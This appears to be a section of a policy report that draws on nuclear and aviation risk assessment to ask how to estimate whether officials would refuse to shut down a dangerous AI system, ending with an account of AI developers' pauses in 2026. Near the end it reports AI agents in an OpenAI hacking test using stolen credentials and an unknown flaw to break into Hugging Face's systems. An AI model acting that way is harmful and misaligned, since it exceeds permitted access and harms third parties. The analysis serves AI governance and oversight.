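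These figures are less certain than they look. Ghosh and Apostolakis point out that human failures, unlike many hardware failures, aren't random but depend heavily on the situation. They consider the modelling of human error an important source of uncertainty in reactor risk assessments.

None of SPAR-H's eight factors is specifically for reluctance to take an expensive step. An analyst could allow for reluctance under "work processes", which includes safety culture and support from management, but poor work processes only double the chance of a failed diagnosis. Another NRC method, ATHEANA, suits the problem better because analysts who use it look for circumstances in which a well-trained crew would find the wrong choice reasonable, and fear of a large bill could easily be one of them.

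### Feed and bleed at Davis-Besse

The need to estimate reluctance became obvious early on June 9, 1985, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. Davis-Besse normally removes that heat through two steam generators, which need a steady supply of water. If the supply fails, operators can use "feed and bleed" cooling, in which pumps feed cold water into the reactor's own cooling system while open valves bleed hot water out.

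Feed and bleed can protect the core, but it releases radioactive water inside the containment building. One operator described the method as drastic, and the NRC's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985) estimated that the plant would have to stay shut for days of cleanup even if the method worked.

At 1:35 a.m. one of the two main feedwater pumps stopped. An operator tried to keep the reactor's pressure below the level that triggers a shutdown, but it kept rising, and within 30 seconds the automatic system shut the reactor down without needing an order that someone could have refused. Two steam valves then closed when they shouldn't have, cutting off steam to the other main pump. An operator trying to start the emergency supply pressed the wrong pair of buttons, both emergency pumps shut off, and two valves stayed shut when they should have reopened.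 By 1:44 the operators could no longer restore the water from the control room, and their colleagues were running to locked rooms deep in the plant to do it by hand.

The plant's procedure required feed and bleed once both steam generators had boiled dry, and one operator recommended it. The operations superintendent told the shift supervisor by telephone to prepare for it if an emergency pump wasn't cooling a steam generator within a minute. The supervisor waited for the crew to get the pumps running, which they did.

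So the supervisor hesitated, but it is less clear that the cost was the reason. The NRC's investigators wrote that he "appreciated the economic consequences" of feed and bleed, but they did not quite conclude that this was why he waited. He told them that he trusted the method and would have used it if necessary, and he already had a good alternative under way.

He also did not know that the procedure's condition had been met. The display meant to show this was out of service, so operators had to look for an 8-inch water level on a gauge that ran to 250 inches. By the investigators' chronology, both generators counted as dry at 1:48:51 and a small startup pump was sending water to one of them by 1:51:30, so feed and bleed was overdue for less than three minutes before some water returned. On the event tree for AI, this failure would be partly at "detected" and only partly at "ordered".

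*Davis-Besse Loss of All Feedwater* (2008), a chapter of an NRC training manual, requires trainees to explain why a supervisor might not want to use feed and bleed. It also reports a later calculation that put the probability of the likeliest path from that night's events to core damage at 0.00468, or about 1 in 214. Feed and bleed fails on that path, and the NRC comments that the supervisor's hesitancy could have led to such a failure. The same branch can therefore cover both equipment failure and a decision not to act, though the chapter gives no separate probability for the hesitation.

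Smith and Borgonovo, in *Decision Making During Nuclear Power Plant Incidents*, model the decisions people make during an incident. They argue that the usual analysis of near misses falls short because it doesn't formally examine what people decided. Their decision tree for Davis-Besse includes the supervisor's choice between waiting for the emergency pumps and starting feed and bleed. Waiting might avoid the economic loss from feed and bleed, but might leave too little time for it to work. They took the 20 probabilities they needed from a risk model of another plant, human reliability methods and experts.

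In their model, the best choice at that point was to go directly to feed and bleed. But they scored each outcome only by whether the core was damaged, with −1 for damage and 1 for no damage. A supervisor who also gave some weight to the cleanup might reasonably have waited longer. Someone has to choose the weights before calling a decision wrong, and officials in the hospital case would disagree about them far more than nuclear engineers do.

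Smith and Borgonovo also suggest how to investigate such a disagreement. The person on the spot may have overlooked an option or a possible event, judged the probabilities differently, or wanted a different outcome. Analysts could sort refused shutdowns in the same way, which would show differences that a single probability of refusal hides. A minister who doubts the regulator's evidence may need an independent test of the model, while one who accepts the evidence but puts uninterrupted care first may need a manual fallback.

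### What reactor models leave out

Ghosh and Apostolakis divide the human side of reactor safety into the individual, the organization, and the organization's environment, which includes regulators and finance. Human reliability analysis deals mainly with individuals. Reactor models usually have no branch for managers who postpone an inspection or a regulator who lets a plant keep running. Nelson (2009), in *Integrating Risk Management and Safety Culture in a Framework*, states that probabilistic risk assessment doesn't treat organizational factors and that the industry addresses them in other ways.

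The figures indirectly reflect some of the influence of bad maintenance, because analysts take many failure rates from operating experience, which includes pumps that failed for that reason. They don't reflect ministers' influence in this way, because there is hardly any experience of calls to shut down dangerous AI systems.

The omission is substantial. Ghosh and Apostolakis describe a review of 48 events at American plants, which found human errors among the root causes of 37 and counted 270 errors in those events. Most were latent errors, such as design flaws or badly written procedures, that lay hidden until something exposed them. Twelve, or about 4 percent, were failures to correct a known deficiency, the closest thing in the data to a refused shutdown. The sample was small, though, and a count of errors doesn't show how much each one added to the risk.

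The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* (1984), a draft guide to using the method in regulation, opens with the questions that the agency has to answer. It leaves "How safe should plants be?" outside PRA because that question involves sociopolitical considerations, and uses PRA to help with others, such as how safe the plants are and whether they need to improve. Supporters of a narrow metric could fairly say that a minister who weighs a shutdown against disruption to hospitals is answering the question that the NRC left outside PRA.

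A reactor model also does not need a branch for the regulator's decisions, because core damage frequency is a rate. If a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage each year, letting it run for five more years adds a risk of about 1 in 2,000. The decision changes how long the public is exposed, but not the yearly rate. AI analysts could likewise estimate the monthly risk of leaving a dangerous system on, and separately estimate how many months officials would probably leave it on. Ministers could then use the monthly figure without being given a forecast of their own decisions. This method would work badly if the system was becoming more dangerous or harder to stop each month.

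Inspectors assess safety culture, which an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines as the characteristics and attitudes that give safety issues the attention they deserve. Inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) look at whether workers feel able to raise concerns and whether the plant finds and fixes its problems. The IAEA sends review teams to plants that request them. After severe corrosion was found at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002, the NRC required the company to show that its organization had improved before the reactor could restart.

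Analysts usually leave sabotage out of a plant's risk figures as well. An attacker chooses when and where to strike, so past frequencies are a poor guide. The NRC covers sabotage with security rules that describe the kind of attack a plant must resist, and mock attackers test the guards. This is a respectable precedent for keeping deliberate human acts out of the main figure, but it depends on someone else being responsible for dealing with those acts, and no inspector tests whether a cabinet would act on a warning about AI.

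### Attempts to put the organization into the figures

Researchers have tried to model organizational factors directly. The omega factor splits an individual component's failure rate into an inherent part and a part due to the organization, and compares the two. Its developers reviewed ten years of reports on the pumps that spray water inside containment buildings and attributed 75 percent of the failures, or three for every inherent one, to organizational factors such as weak procedures or training.

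If analysts already use observed failure rates, the omega factor doesn't necessarily raise the total. It shows how much of the total better management might remove. A split report is useful mainly for the same reason.

The Work Process Analysis Model (WPAM) deals with failures that happen together. Reactor analysts list the smallest combinations of failures that would damage the core, and they can badly underestimate the probability of a combination if they treat its parts as independent. If two maintenance errors each have a 1 in 100 chance and are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. If the same rushed department does both jobs, the second error might have a 1 in 10 chance once the first has happened, which makes the chance of both 1 in 1,000, ten times as high.

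WPAM analysts score how closely the failures in each combination are related, based on the work process, team, type of failure and equipment. For example, two human errors of the same type score 1.0, two of different types score 0.5, and two unrelated hardware failures score 0.01. Experts also weight each organizational factor by importance. In a preliminary case study, the method roughly doubled the estimated core damage frequency. This suggests organizational factors can matter a great deal, but the result depends on expert weights and assigned scores, so it can't show that doubling is typical.

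The System-Action-Management approach, SAM, which Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Dean Murphy developed, is the closest to what a wide AI metric would need. The analyst starts with the ways in which a system can fail, works back to the decisions and actions that affect them, and then to the management factors that affect those decisions. Experts supply many of the probabilities. In simplified form:

P(failure) = sum over actions of P(failure given the action) × P(the action given management)

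In the hospital model, the actions are ordering a shutdown and refusing one. The worked example's starting values again give a 33.5 percent chance that the system keeps running. SAM adds a link between the chance of a shutdown order and something a government can change, such as whether it has a fund to pay suppliers during a shutdown.

None of these models has become standard. Ghosh and Apostolakis find no consensus on how to include organizational factors in a PRA, and think it unclear whether anyone can. There is too little data linking organizations to failures, and organizations change faster than equipment. Many become vigilant after an accident and then gradually relax, so a figure that is right today may be wrong in two years. An exploratory study for EPRI modelled how eight plant processes affect risk over time, but plants didn't collect the data that researchers would need to check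 the model.

Later work hasn't removed these difficulties. Abolhelm, Pence and colleagues describe a framework called SoTeRiA in *Toward Demonstrating the Monetary Value of Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014). It uses simulations and networks of probabilities to connect safety culture to a plant's event trees, but researchers were still working on how to measure its factors. The same paper reviews evidence on how companies' finances relate to safety, which would matter to anyone using commercial pressure to predict refusals. One study of American nuclear utilities found no link between a company's finances and its regulatory violations, while another found weaker safety at less profitable companies.

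These problems would be worse for *w*, because cabinets would face calls for a shutdown far less often than utilities carry out maintenance. But Ghosh and Apostolakis don't think the problems justify ignoring the organization. If its influence is large and nearly impossible to model, they want additional strategies used alongside the PRA results. A narrow metric would likewise need to be published with other evidence about refusals.

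### Aircraft certification and the crew

Aircraft regulators come much closer to using a narrow metric. American and European regulators approve a large passenger aircraft only after its manufacturer shows that dangerous equipment failures are rare enough for their severity.

| Effect of the failure | Required likelihood | Approximate limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major: a significant loss of safety margin or extra work for the crew | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
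| Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in 1 billion |

The last figure comes from rough arithmetic. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused around a tenth of them. Regulators didn't want new designs to do worse, so they allowed one accident in 10 million flight hours from all such failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share.

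The targets don't include a forecast of pilot error, and according to the guidance on meeting them, nobody can usefully put a number on it. An analyst may treat the crew's correct response to a failure as certain if the failure gives them a clear warning and the response doesn't demand unusual skill or too much work. In the terms of the worked example, this sets *w* at 1. The assumption can be badly wrong, as it was with the Boeing 737 MAX.

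This is a precedent for measuring the machine separately from the people. Engineers know what they have to improve, and a manufacturer can't blame the airline for a weak design. But a limit of 1 in 1 billion applies to one kind of failure, not to a passenger's overall chance of dying in a crash. The narrow AI metric would be useful as a similar design target, but calling it the risk of losing control would encourage readers to mistake it for the overall risk.

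### Loss of control in flight

Aviation investigators also use an accident category called "loss of control in flight" for cases where an aircraft in the air goes out of control or departs from its intended flight path, for instance because it has stalled. The cause might be ice, a broken component or a pilot who pulled the nose up too far. An accident can therefore count as loss of control even if every control on the aircraft worked, which weakens the claim that the term has to mean that a control has broken.

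The narrow side can answer by pointing to the word "intended". A pilot who deliberately flies into a mountain has the aircraft on the path he intends. The international list of accident categories puts suicide, hijacking and sabotage under security, not loss of control, so aviation still counts the crash but classifies it separately.

Ministers who refuse a shutdown don't intend the harm, however. They are more like a crew that hears a storm warning and flies on to avoid an expensive diversion. If the aircraft later stalls in the storm, investigators will class the accident as a loss of control, and they may well name the decision to continue among its causes. There was no loss of control if the aircraft lands safely, however reckless the decision. Much like the permanent-loss rule, an AI metric that followed this practice would count a refusal only once it had led to an actual loss.

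Aviation uses "loss of control" in more than one sense. Stix and colleagues found that it can also refer to a remote pilot who can't command a drone. That sense is about ability, so it excludes a pilot who could bring the drone down but chose not to. Anyone who cites aviation in support of either AI metric should first say which of the two senses they mean.

### Organizational causes and who may accept a risk

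Aviation examines the organizational causes of crashes in a separate part of its safety work, accident investigation. Many investigators use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed for the US Navy and Marine Corps. They based it on the psychologist James Reason's comparison of a safety system to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident gets through only when the holes line up.

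An investigator using HFACS works upward through four levels:

- **Unsafe acts** are the errors and rule violations of the crew.
- **Preconditions** are circumstances such as fatigue or poor communication.
- **Unsafe supervision** includes failing to correct a known problem.
- **Organizational influences** include budgets, culture and pressure to keep to a schedule.

If a company's managers refused a shutdown, their refusal would fit at the upper levels of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). A cabinet's refusal would fall beyond those levels, although some adaptations of HFACS for other industries add a level for regulators and politics.

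HFACS records the causes of accidents without changing what counts as an accident. Analysts can use it to find that schedule pressure was present in, say, 30 of 100 crashes, but that isn't the chance that schedule pressure will cause a crash, because nobody has coded the many flights that landed safely under the same pressure. To estimate *w*, analysts would need a record of every call for a shutdown, including those officials granted and those they refused without any harm following.

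Safety management systems could supply such a record. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets standards for civil flying, requires countries to make their airlines run one. An airline sets a safety policy, looks for hazards and decides what to do about them, checks whether its measures work, and trains its staff. It must also name an executive accountable for safety and specify which levels of management may accept a safety risk.

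An AI developer could easily adopt that last requirement, which would address Carlucci and colleagues' finding that published documents give nobody clear authority to restrict a system. If the developer also logged each request to withdraw a model, who decided, and why, analysts would eventually have some evidence about willingness that didn't rely on promises. The system doesn't produce a probability of refusal by itself, and an airline with excellent paperwork can still make a bad decision.

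### Operators follow procedures and cabinets do not

Nuclear risk assessment is a strong precedent for a wide metric when the person who might not act is an operator. A shift supervisor holds a licence, practises emergencies in a simulator and has a written procedure that says when to start feed-and-bleed cooling. He can start it without asking the company's board. His task is also fairly well defined, since everyone agrees that he should keep the core cool. Even so, human reliability analysis (HRA) can give only a rough estimate of the probability that he will act in time.

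A cabinet has almost none of this. Ministers usually have no procedure for shutting down an AI system that a country depends on, and where one exists, they can often change it if they dislike it. They answer to patients, suppliers and voters who want different things, and an election can replace all of them at once. HRA's starting value of 1 in 100 for a failed diagnosis does not apply to ministers, who may understand the danger and still decide against a shutdown. An analyst who used that number for a government would be presenting a political guess as an engineering estimate.

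A government could narrow this difference by giving the regulator the authority to order a shutdown under a criterion agreed beforehand, and by rehearsing the shutdown with the hospitals and the operator. The decision would then look much more like the supervisor's, and HRA would be a more reasonable place to start. For some dangers, the government could also make the shutdown automatic, as it was at Davis-Besse, though an AI system that switched itself off by mistake could seriously harm patients.

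Nuclear and aviation regulators have left decisions reserved for the cabinet out of their figures, partly because neither industry has a tested method for estimating what the cabinet will do. This omission is good evidence that the refusal figure will be uncertain, but weak evidence that a measure of risk should exclude refusals.

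## Nuclear and aviation cases in which a protective step was possible and was held back

Accident records include several decisions that resemble a refused shutdown, although regulators and company managers, rather than cabinets, made most of them. Three well-documented cases involve the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and the Boeing 737 MAX airliner.

### Davis-Besse, 2001–02

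Sixteen years after its supervisor hesitated over feed and bleed, Davis-Besse faced a problem that developed more slowly. The steel vessel that holds the reactor has a lid about 6 inches thick, and 69 narrow tubes called nozzles pass through it. In 2001 engineers found cracked nozzles at a plant in South Carolina. If a crack runs far enough around a nozzle, the nozzle can shoot out of the lid and let the water that cools the core escape through the hole. Inspecting the nozzles thoroughly required shutting down the reactor. The NRC asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect theirs by December 31, 2001, or explain why they could safely wait.

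FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until its planned refuelling stop at the end of March 2002. The NRC's staff had good reason to expect leaks, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked, leaking nozzles, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too.

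The plant's operating rules allowed no leakage from this part of the cooling system, which looks like a shutdown criterion agreed beforehand. But the NRC decided it needed direct proof of a leak, which it could get only by shutting the reactor down to look. A criterion for the hospital model could fail in the same way if the regulator had to take the model offline to prove a breach. The criterion would also have to specify how much evidence is enough.

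The staff drafted a shutdown order on the different ground that a hazardous condition *might* exist. The agency had no guidance for such orders, so the staff borrowed five safety principles from its guidance on licence changes. In mid-September they concluded that Davis-Besse met only one of the five, and they later doubted that it met even that one.

At the end of November, the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to its commissioners and asked whether the company could do anything to change the agency's mind. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by February 16, run the reactor 7 degrees Fahrenheit cooler, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. The NRC accepted the offer within days.

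One NRC official called the measures "window dressing". The staff did think the operator would reduce the risk significantly, but after approving the delay they learned that FirstEnergy planned to give the task to someone with other duties. Still, the managers did not simply overrule a clear warning. When they asked the staff about running the plant until February, some were worried, but none said the cracks were probably bad enough to eject a nozzle.

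Sources disagree about whether money decided the matter. According to the trade magazine ENR, the NRC's inspector general concluded that the staff had allowed the delay largely because of what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy. Meserve (2003), the agency's chairman, replied for all the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, accepting one of the five findings in part and calling the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading".

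GAO found nothing in the agency's records to support or refute the claim about money. The staff could properly have considered the cost, since the inspector general found that doing so was consistent with the agency's goal of reducing unnecessary burdens on companies, a finding the NRC quotes in its detailed reply. FirstEnergy's motives are a little clearer. Ghosh and Apostolakis report that the company's later investigation found a bonus scheme that rewarded senior staff more for production than for safety.

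### What the Davis-Besse figures said

The NRC's staff estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year that a nozzle would fail and cause a serious leak, and a chance of about 1 in 370 that such a leak would damage the core. Multiplied together, these gave an increase of about 0.000054 a year, or 1 in 18,500, in the plant's core damage frequency. This roughly doubled the plant's previous risk and was over five times the increase of 0.00001 at which the NRC would generally refuse a licence change under its guidance.

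NRC officials replied that the extra risk would last only seven weeks, so the chance of core damage during the delay was about 1 in 200,000. They said they had sometimes accepted much higher risks at other plants. But the agency's guidance on temporarily relaxing a plant's operating rules suggested a limit of 1 in 2 million, a tenth of that risk. The agency also disputed having used a yearly figure of 0.000054, but GAO found no evidence of the lower figure until February 2004, after GAO's consultants had challenged the estimate.

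The consultants thought the true figure was higher. The staff had considered only cracks that run around a nozzle, and had left out corrosion. They apparently assumed that leaking coolant would flash into steam and leave behind harmless dry boric acid, although French plants had reported corrosion from such leaks during the previous decade. According to an internal NRC memo from 1994, a leak could corrode the lid, but would take at least six to nine years to threaten it. By 2001, one nozzle at Davis-Besse had probably been leaking for about that long.

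The staff also didn't calculate a margin of error, which the consultants believed would have been wide enough to make the estimate of questionable value. NRC's *Issues and Recommendations for Advancement of PRA Technology in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2003), a study for the agency's reactor safety advisers, similarly found that earlier assessments of nozzle cracking had taken too little account of gaps in knowledge and of other ways the damage might develop.

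One official ignored the estimate, another favoured the order because he thought the data too thin, and others accepted the February date largely because of the estimate.

FirstEnergy shut the reactor down in February 2002 as agreed. On March 7, it found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple through the lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick held back the cooling water, and it had bulged and begun to crack. The lining held, so there was no accident, but the plant stayed shut for two years.

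NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) later estimated the probability of core damage in the year before the shutdown at about 6 in 1,000. When NRC (2004) announced the preliminary result, it said only four American events since 1979 had rated higher, including the 1985 emergency at Davis-Besse.

That figure covers a whole year, not just the delay, and it includes two faults that FirstEnergy reported only after the shutdown: debris that could block the supply of recirculated cooling water, and pumps that the debris could wreck. The same analysis gives a separate figure for nozzle failures alone over six weeks. The last two rows below are rough because they take six weeks' share of a yearly figure.

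| What the estimate counts | Chance of core damage during the delay |
|---|---|
| Nozzle failure, as the NRC estimated it (seven weeks) | 0.000005 |
| Nozzle failure, as re-estimated in 2005 (six weeks) | 0.000006 |
| Nozzle failure and the hole in the lid | About 0.00007 |
| All of these plus the debris and pump faults | About 0.0007 |

At Davis-Besse, the staff's calculation of the risk from the nozzles was about right, but the full risk was more than 100 times as high because of other problems they didn't know about. Guesses about political will may be unreliable, but the engineering estimate in this case was also very wrong.

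None of these figures includes a probability for the decision to let the reactor run. The 2005 analysis has branches for operators' actions, such as a 6 percent chance that they fail to cool the plant quickly enough after a medium-sized leak, but none for a regulator withdrawing an order. The NRC's choice affects the result only through the number of weeks the reactor ran.

GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance on when to shut a plant down. The NRC disagreed, saying that its existing rules covered the vast majority of situations and that senior managers should decide the rest. At least one company, Northeast Utilities, which ran the Millstone plant, had tried something firmer. According to the NRC study, it limited its reactors' operation based on their estimated core damage frequency. Even so, the NRC later set up a task force at Millstone because the plant had operated outside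 its design standards while refuelling.

### Fukushima Daiichi, March 2011

The tsunami of March 11, 2011, knocked out the power that the Fukushima Daiichi plant needed to cool its reactors. Workers could still pump in water with fire engines. Fresh water was scarce and seawater was plentiful, but salt would corrode a reactor so badly that the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), could never use it again.

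The Japanese government and parliament each commissioned an inquiry, and the events they reconstructed are more complicated than a company hesitating to sacrifice its property.

At Unit 1, the site manager, Masao Yoshida, told workers around midday on March 12 to prepare to use seawater. The fresh water ran out that afternoon, an explosion damaged the hoses, and seawater began to flow at 7:04 p.m. So most of the delay had physical causes. Soon afterwards, a TEPCO executive at the prime minister's office phoned Yoshida and told him to stop because the prime minister had not yet approved. Officials there were discussing whether seawater might restart the nuclear chain reaction, a safety concern, though a mistaken one. TEPCO's head office backed the instruction. Yoshida announced over the video link that he was stopping, but he had already told the man in charge of the pumping to ignore the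 announcement.

The cost of losing a reactor seems to have mattered more at Unit 3. Early on March 13, workers had a seawater line ready. According to the government's inquiry, Yoshida switched to fresh water after a call from TEPCO staff at the prime minister's office, who passed on the view that seawater would mean scrapping the reactor. The switch may have done little harm at first, because the pressure inside the reactor kept the fire engines from pumping anything in until after 9 a.m. But the fresh water ran out soon after noon, and workers needed nearly an hour to switch back to seawater.

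That evening the site was planning to use seawater in Unit 2. In a video conference that TEPCO later released, someone at head office asked whether the site could wait for fresh water, since seawater would corrode the equipment, which would be a waste. Yoshida replied that waiting would lose time.

Nobody had a risk figure for any of these choices. TEPCO's published risk assessments covered failures inside the plant but not tsunamis. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi, where the oldest reactor buildings stood on ground 10 metres above the sea. Managers asked for further study, and the company built no new seawall before the 2011 tsunami.

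The cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted. Yoshida's disobedience probably made little difference at Unit 1, where the fuel had begun to melt on the first evening. Later studies found that most of the injected water leaked away through other pipes before it reached the core.

No metric then in use could have included the instruction to stop pumping water. TEPCO's formal accident plans didn't cover pumping water from fire engines, so its assessments had no branch for whether workers would do it or whether someone in Tokyo would tell them not to.

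The case also complicates the "ordered" fork of the event tree, because the protective step went ahead against orders. An engineer at the hospital operator might likewise switch the model off without permission, though a metric could hardly rely on that. The case also shows how easily a record of refusals can be wrong. In May 2011 TEPCO was still saying that workers had stopped pumping at Unit 1 for 55 minutes. It corrected the account later that month, after Yoshida explained what he had done. An analyst who used the first account would have counted a refusal that halted the cooling, when the refusal had no effect.

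### The Boeing 737 MAX, October 2018 to March 2019

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had sent false readings to flight-control software, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator that had certified the MAX, could have grounded it until Boeing changed the software. Instead, on November 7, it ordered airlines to tell their pilots how to recognise the problem and respond.

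Hardly anyone in authority was asking for a grounding at this point. The closest thing to a request came on November 27, when representatives of American Airlines' pilots pressed Boeing to seek an emergency order for a software fix. Such an order would probably have taken the MAX out of service. Boeing's executives said they didn't want to rush the fix and that they expected pilots to cope in the meantime.

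In early December the FAA estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its life if nobody fixed the software. For this estimate, the FAA assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. A committee of the House of Representatives made the analysis public a year later.

The forecast is somewhat less damning than it sounds, because it covered about 4,800 aircraft over some 45 years, and the FAA never meant to leave the software unchanged for that long. Fewer than 400 of the aircraft were flying at the time. If each carried the same risk every year, the forecast implied a roughly 1 percent chance that one would crash in the next three months. The FAA judged that the warning to pilots was enough while Boeing worked on the fix.

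About three months later, on March 10, 2019, the same software pushed down the nose of an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, which crashed and killed 157 people. The analysis probably overestimated what pilots would be able to do, although events with a 1 percent chance do happen.

China grounded the MAX on March 11, and Indonesia followed the same day. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union acted on March 12, while the FAA still said it saw no basis for a grounding. Canada grounded the aircraft on March 13, and the United States did so a few hours later, citing new satellite data and evidence from the wreckage.

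In 2023 the US Transportation Department's inspector general reported that individual engineers in the FAA's Seattle office had recommended a grounding after the second crash, before the agency ordered one. One engineer's preliminary estimate was a 25 percent chance of another accident within 60 days, more than 13 times the risk that the agency's guidelines allowed. Officials told the inspector general that the analysis was incomplete because it lacked detailed flight data.

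The delay that best fits the definition of a refused shutdown is the one in which managers held back while insiders called for a grounding. It lasted about three days, and nobody was hurt. The decision that led to 157 deaths fits less well because so few people had asked for a different one.

The FAA's December analysis treated the pilots' response as a probability but did not forecast whether the FAA itself would ground the aircraft. Supporters of a narrow metric recommend leaving such decisions open in this way, but the agency still did not ground the aircraft. An airline in Ethiopia also faced the risk that the FAA would not act, which the analysis did not estimate.

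China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did, and each country could protect its own airspace, so there was no single probability that "the authorities" would act. A country that borders the one with the hospital model cannot protect itself in the same way if only the operator can switch the model off.

### Why three accidents cannot give a rate

These cases show that people sometimes hold back a protective step that would work, but the consequences vary. A grounding in December 2018 would almost certainly have prevented the second MAX crash. At Davis-Besse, the delay exposed the public to a risk that never materialised, and at Fukushima's Unit 1, the order to stop had no effect.

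These three cases can't show how often refusals happen, because all three are well known for having ended badly or nearly so. Suppose regulators receive 200 calls for a shutdown over several decades and refuse 50 of them, and one refusal leads to a disaster. Investigators will study that refusal closely, while the other 49 will leave little record beyond meeting minutes. If the regulators had refused 150 calls and still had only one disaster, the public record would look almost the same. The refusal rate is 25 percent in the first scenario and 75 percent in the second, but an analyst who read only accident reports couldn't tell which had occurred.

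Counting shutdown orders wouldn't solve this. GAO calls NRC orders to shut down a plant extremely unusual, but a company may also stop voluntarily once it knows an order is coming, as FirstEnergy partly did. The NRC makes about 1,500 licensing decisions a year, and those figures don't show how many of the decisions involved someone on the staff who wanted a plant to stop.

The NRC's precursor programme would provide a better sample than three famous accidents, because it looks for events that could have led to core damage but didn't. It had identified 18 events since 1979 that would rate as "significant". Researchers could check whether anyone had called for a protective step in each case and what happened to the request. The sample would still leave out every refusal at a plant that turned out to be sound, and those may well be the majority.

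Hindsight distorts how people judge the cases that do get recorded. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of unfamiliar historical events and told different groups different endings. People tended to rate the ending they had heard as the one that had been likely all along. Similarly, anyone who knows about the hole in the lid at Davis-Besse will find it hard to read the NRC's deliberations without thinking the danger was obvious.

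The anti-nuclear group NIRS argues that the inspection confirmed safety concerns that the NRC's staff and senior managers had raised and the agency had overruled. That is fair for the cracks and leaks, which the staff had predicted, but the hole surprised nearly everyone. If the inspectors had found only hairline cracks, the same decision would probably look like a sensible compromise, and few people outside the industry would have heard of it.

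Knowing the outcome can also make a decision look better. GAO wrote that it did "not necessarily question" the NRC's decision, partly because there had been no accident during the delay. But the decision would have been no worse if the lining had burst in January. Japanese judges have disagreed about a similar question. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen for failing to prepare for a tsunami. A higher court overturned the ruling in 2025, finding that they could not have foreseen the tsunami.

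The best protection against hindsight is a record made at the time. At Davis-Besse, the NRC kept no record of the meeting at which it decided to accept the delay, and it sent FirstEnergy its written reasons a year later, after the hole had been found. A log of requests to shut down AI systems would therefore need to include the evidence, the risk estimate and the reasons, all entered on the day of the decision, so that reviewers could judge each case without being told how it ended.

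Even with such a log, motives would be hard to classify. A shutdown counts as refused only if the reason was political or economic, but the NRC's leaders denied that money had driven their decision, officials in Tokyo were worried about a chain reaction, and the FAA said it was waiting for data. An analyst who excluded every refusal with a plausible technical explanation would have very few left to count. Counting each missed deadline under an agreed criterion, whatever reason officials gave, would be more practical, and their motives could be studied separately when deciding what to fix.

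## What AI companies and governments have done when a shutdown or pause was possible

The evidence on AI comes mostly from companies' own announcements of pauses, whereas investigators reconstructed the nuclear and aviation decisions after something had gone wrong. Nearly all of the AI evidence dates from 2026, and it mainly concerns two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and one US government order.

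| What could be stopped | Who could stop it | Who asked | Decision | How long | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | OpenAI | Nobody; OpenAI was replacing it | Withdrawn, then restored | About a day before OpenAI gave way | Angry users |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Anthropic | US Commerce Department | Shut down, then restored | 19 days | Customers lost access |
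| Training of new models, summer 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Paused | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | "Great cost and delays" |
| Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Parts of development and release delayed | A few weeks | Included in the row above |
| Training of the most capable models, September 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Paused | 11 days | "Real competitive cost" |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | Its researchers | Release halted | Open-ended | A delayed product |
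| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Training delayed | At least six weeks | Part of its lead over rivals |
| New models at five companies, November 2026 | The companies or a court | Four advocacy groups | Lawsuit filed | – | – |

The public was already using GPT-4o and Fable 5 when they were withdrawn. Most of the other decisions are about training and release, where a pause doesn't take away anything customers already have.

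### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of hacking problems to test AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then restarted the work piece by piece. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), that run restarted on August 28, while some smaller experiments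 were still on hold on September 1.

OpenAI says the new security work caused "great cost and delays" but gives no total. It estimates that its expanded monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Experts told Fortune that investigating the hack probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing, excluding the cost of the delay (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

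In August OpenAI also delayed Astra, a new model that it thought might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. By September 1 OpenAI had itself concluded both that Astra had these abilities and that its safeguards were now good enough to release it.

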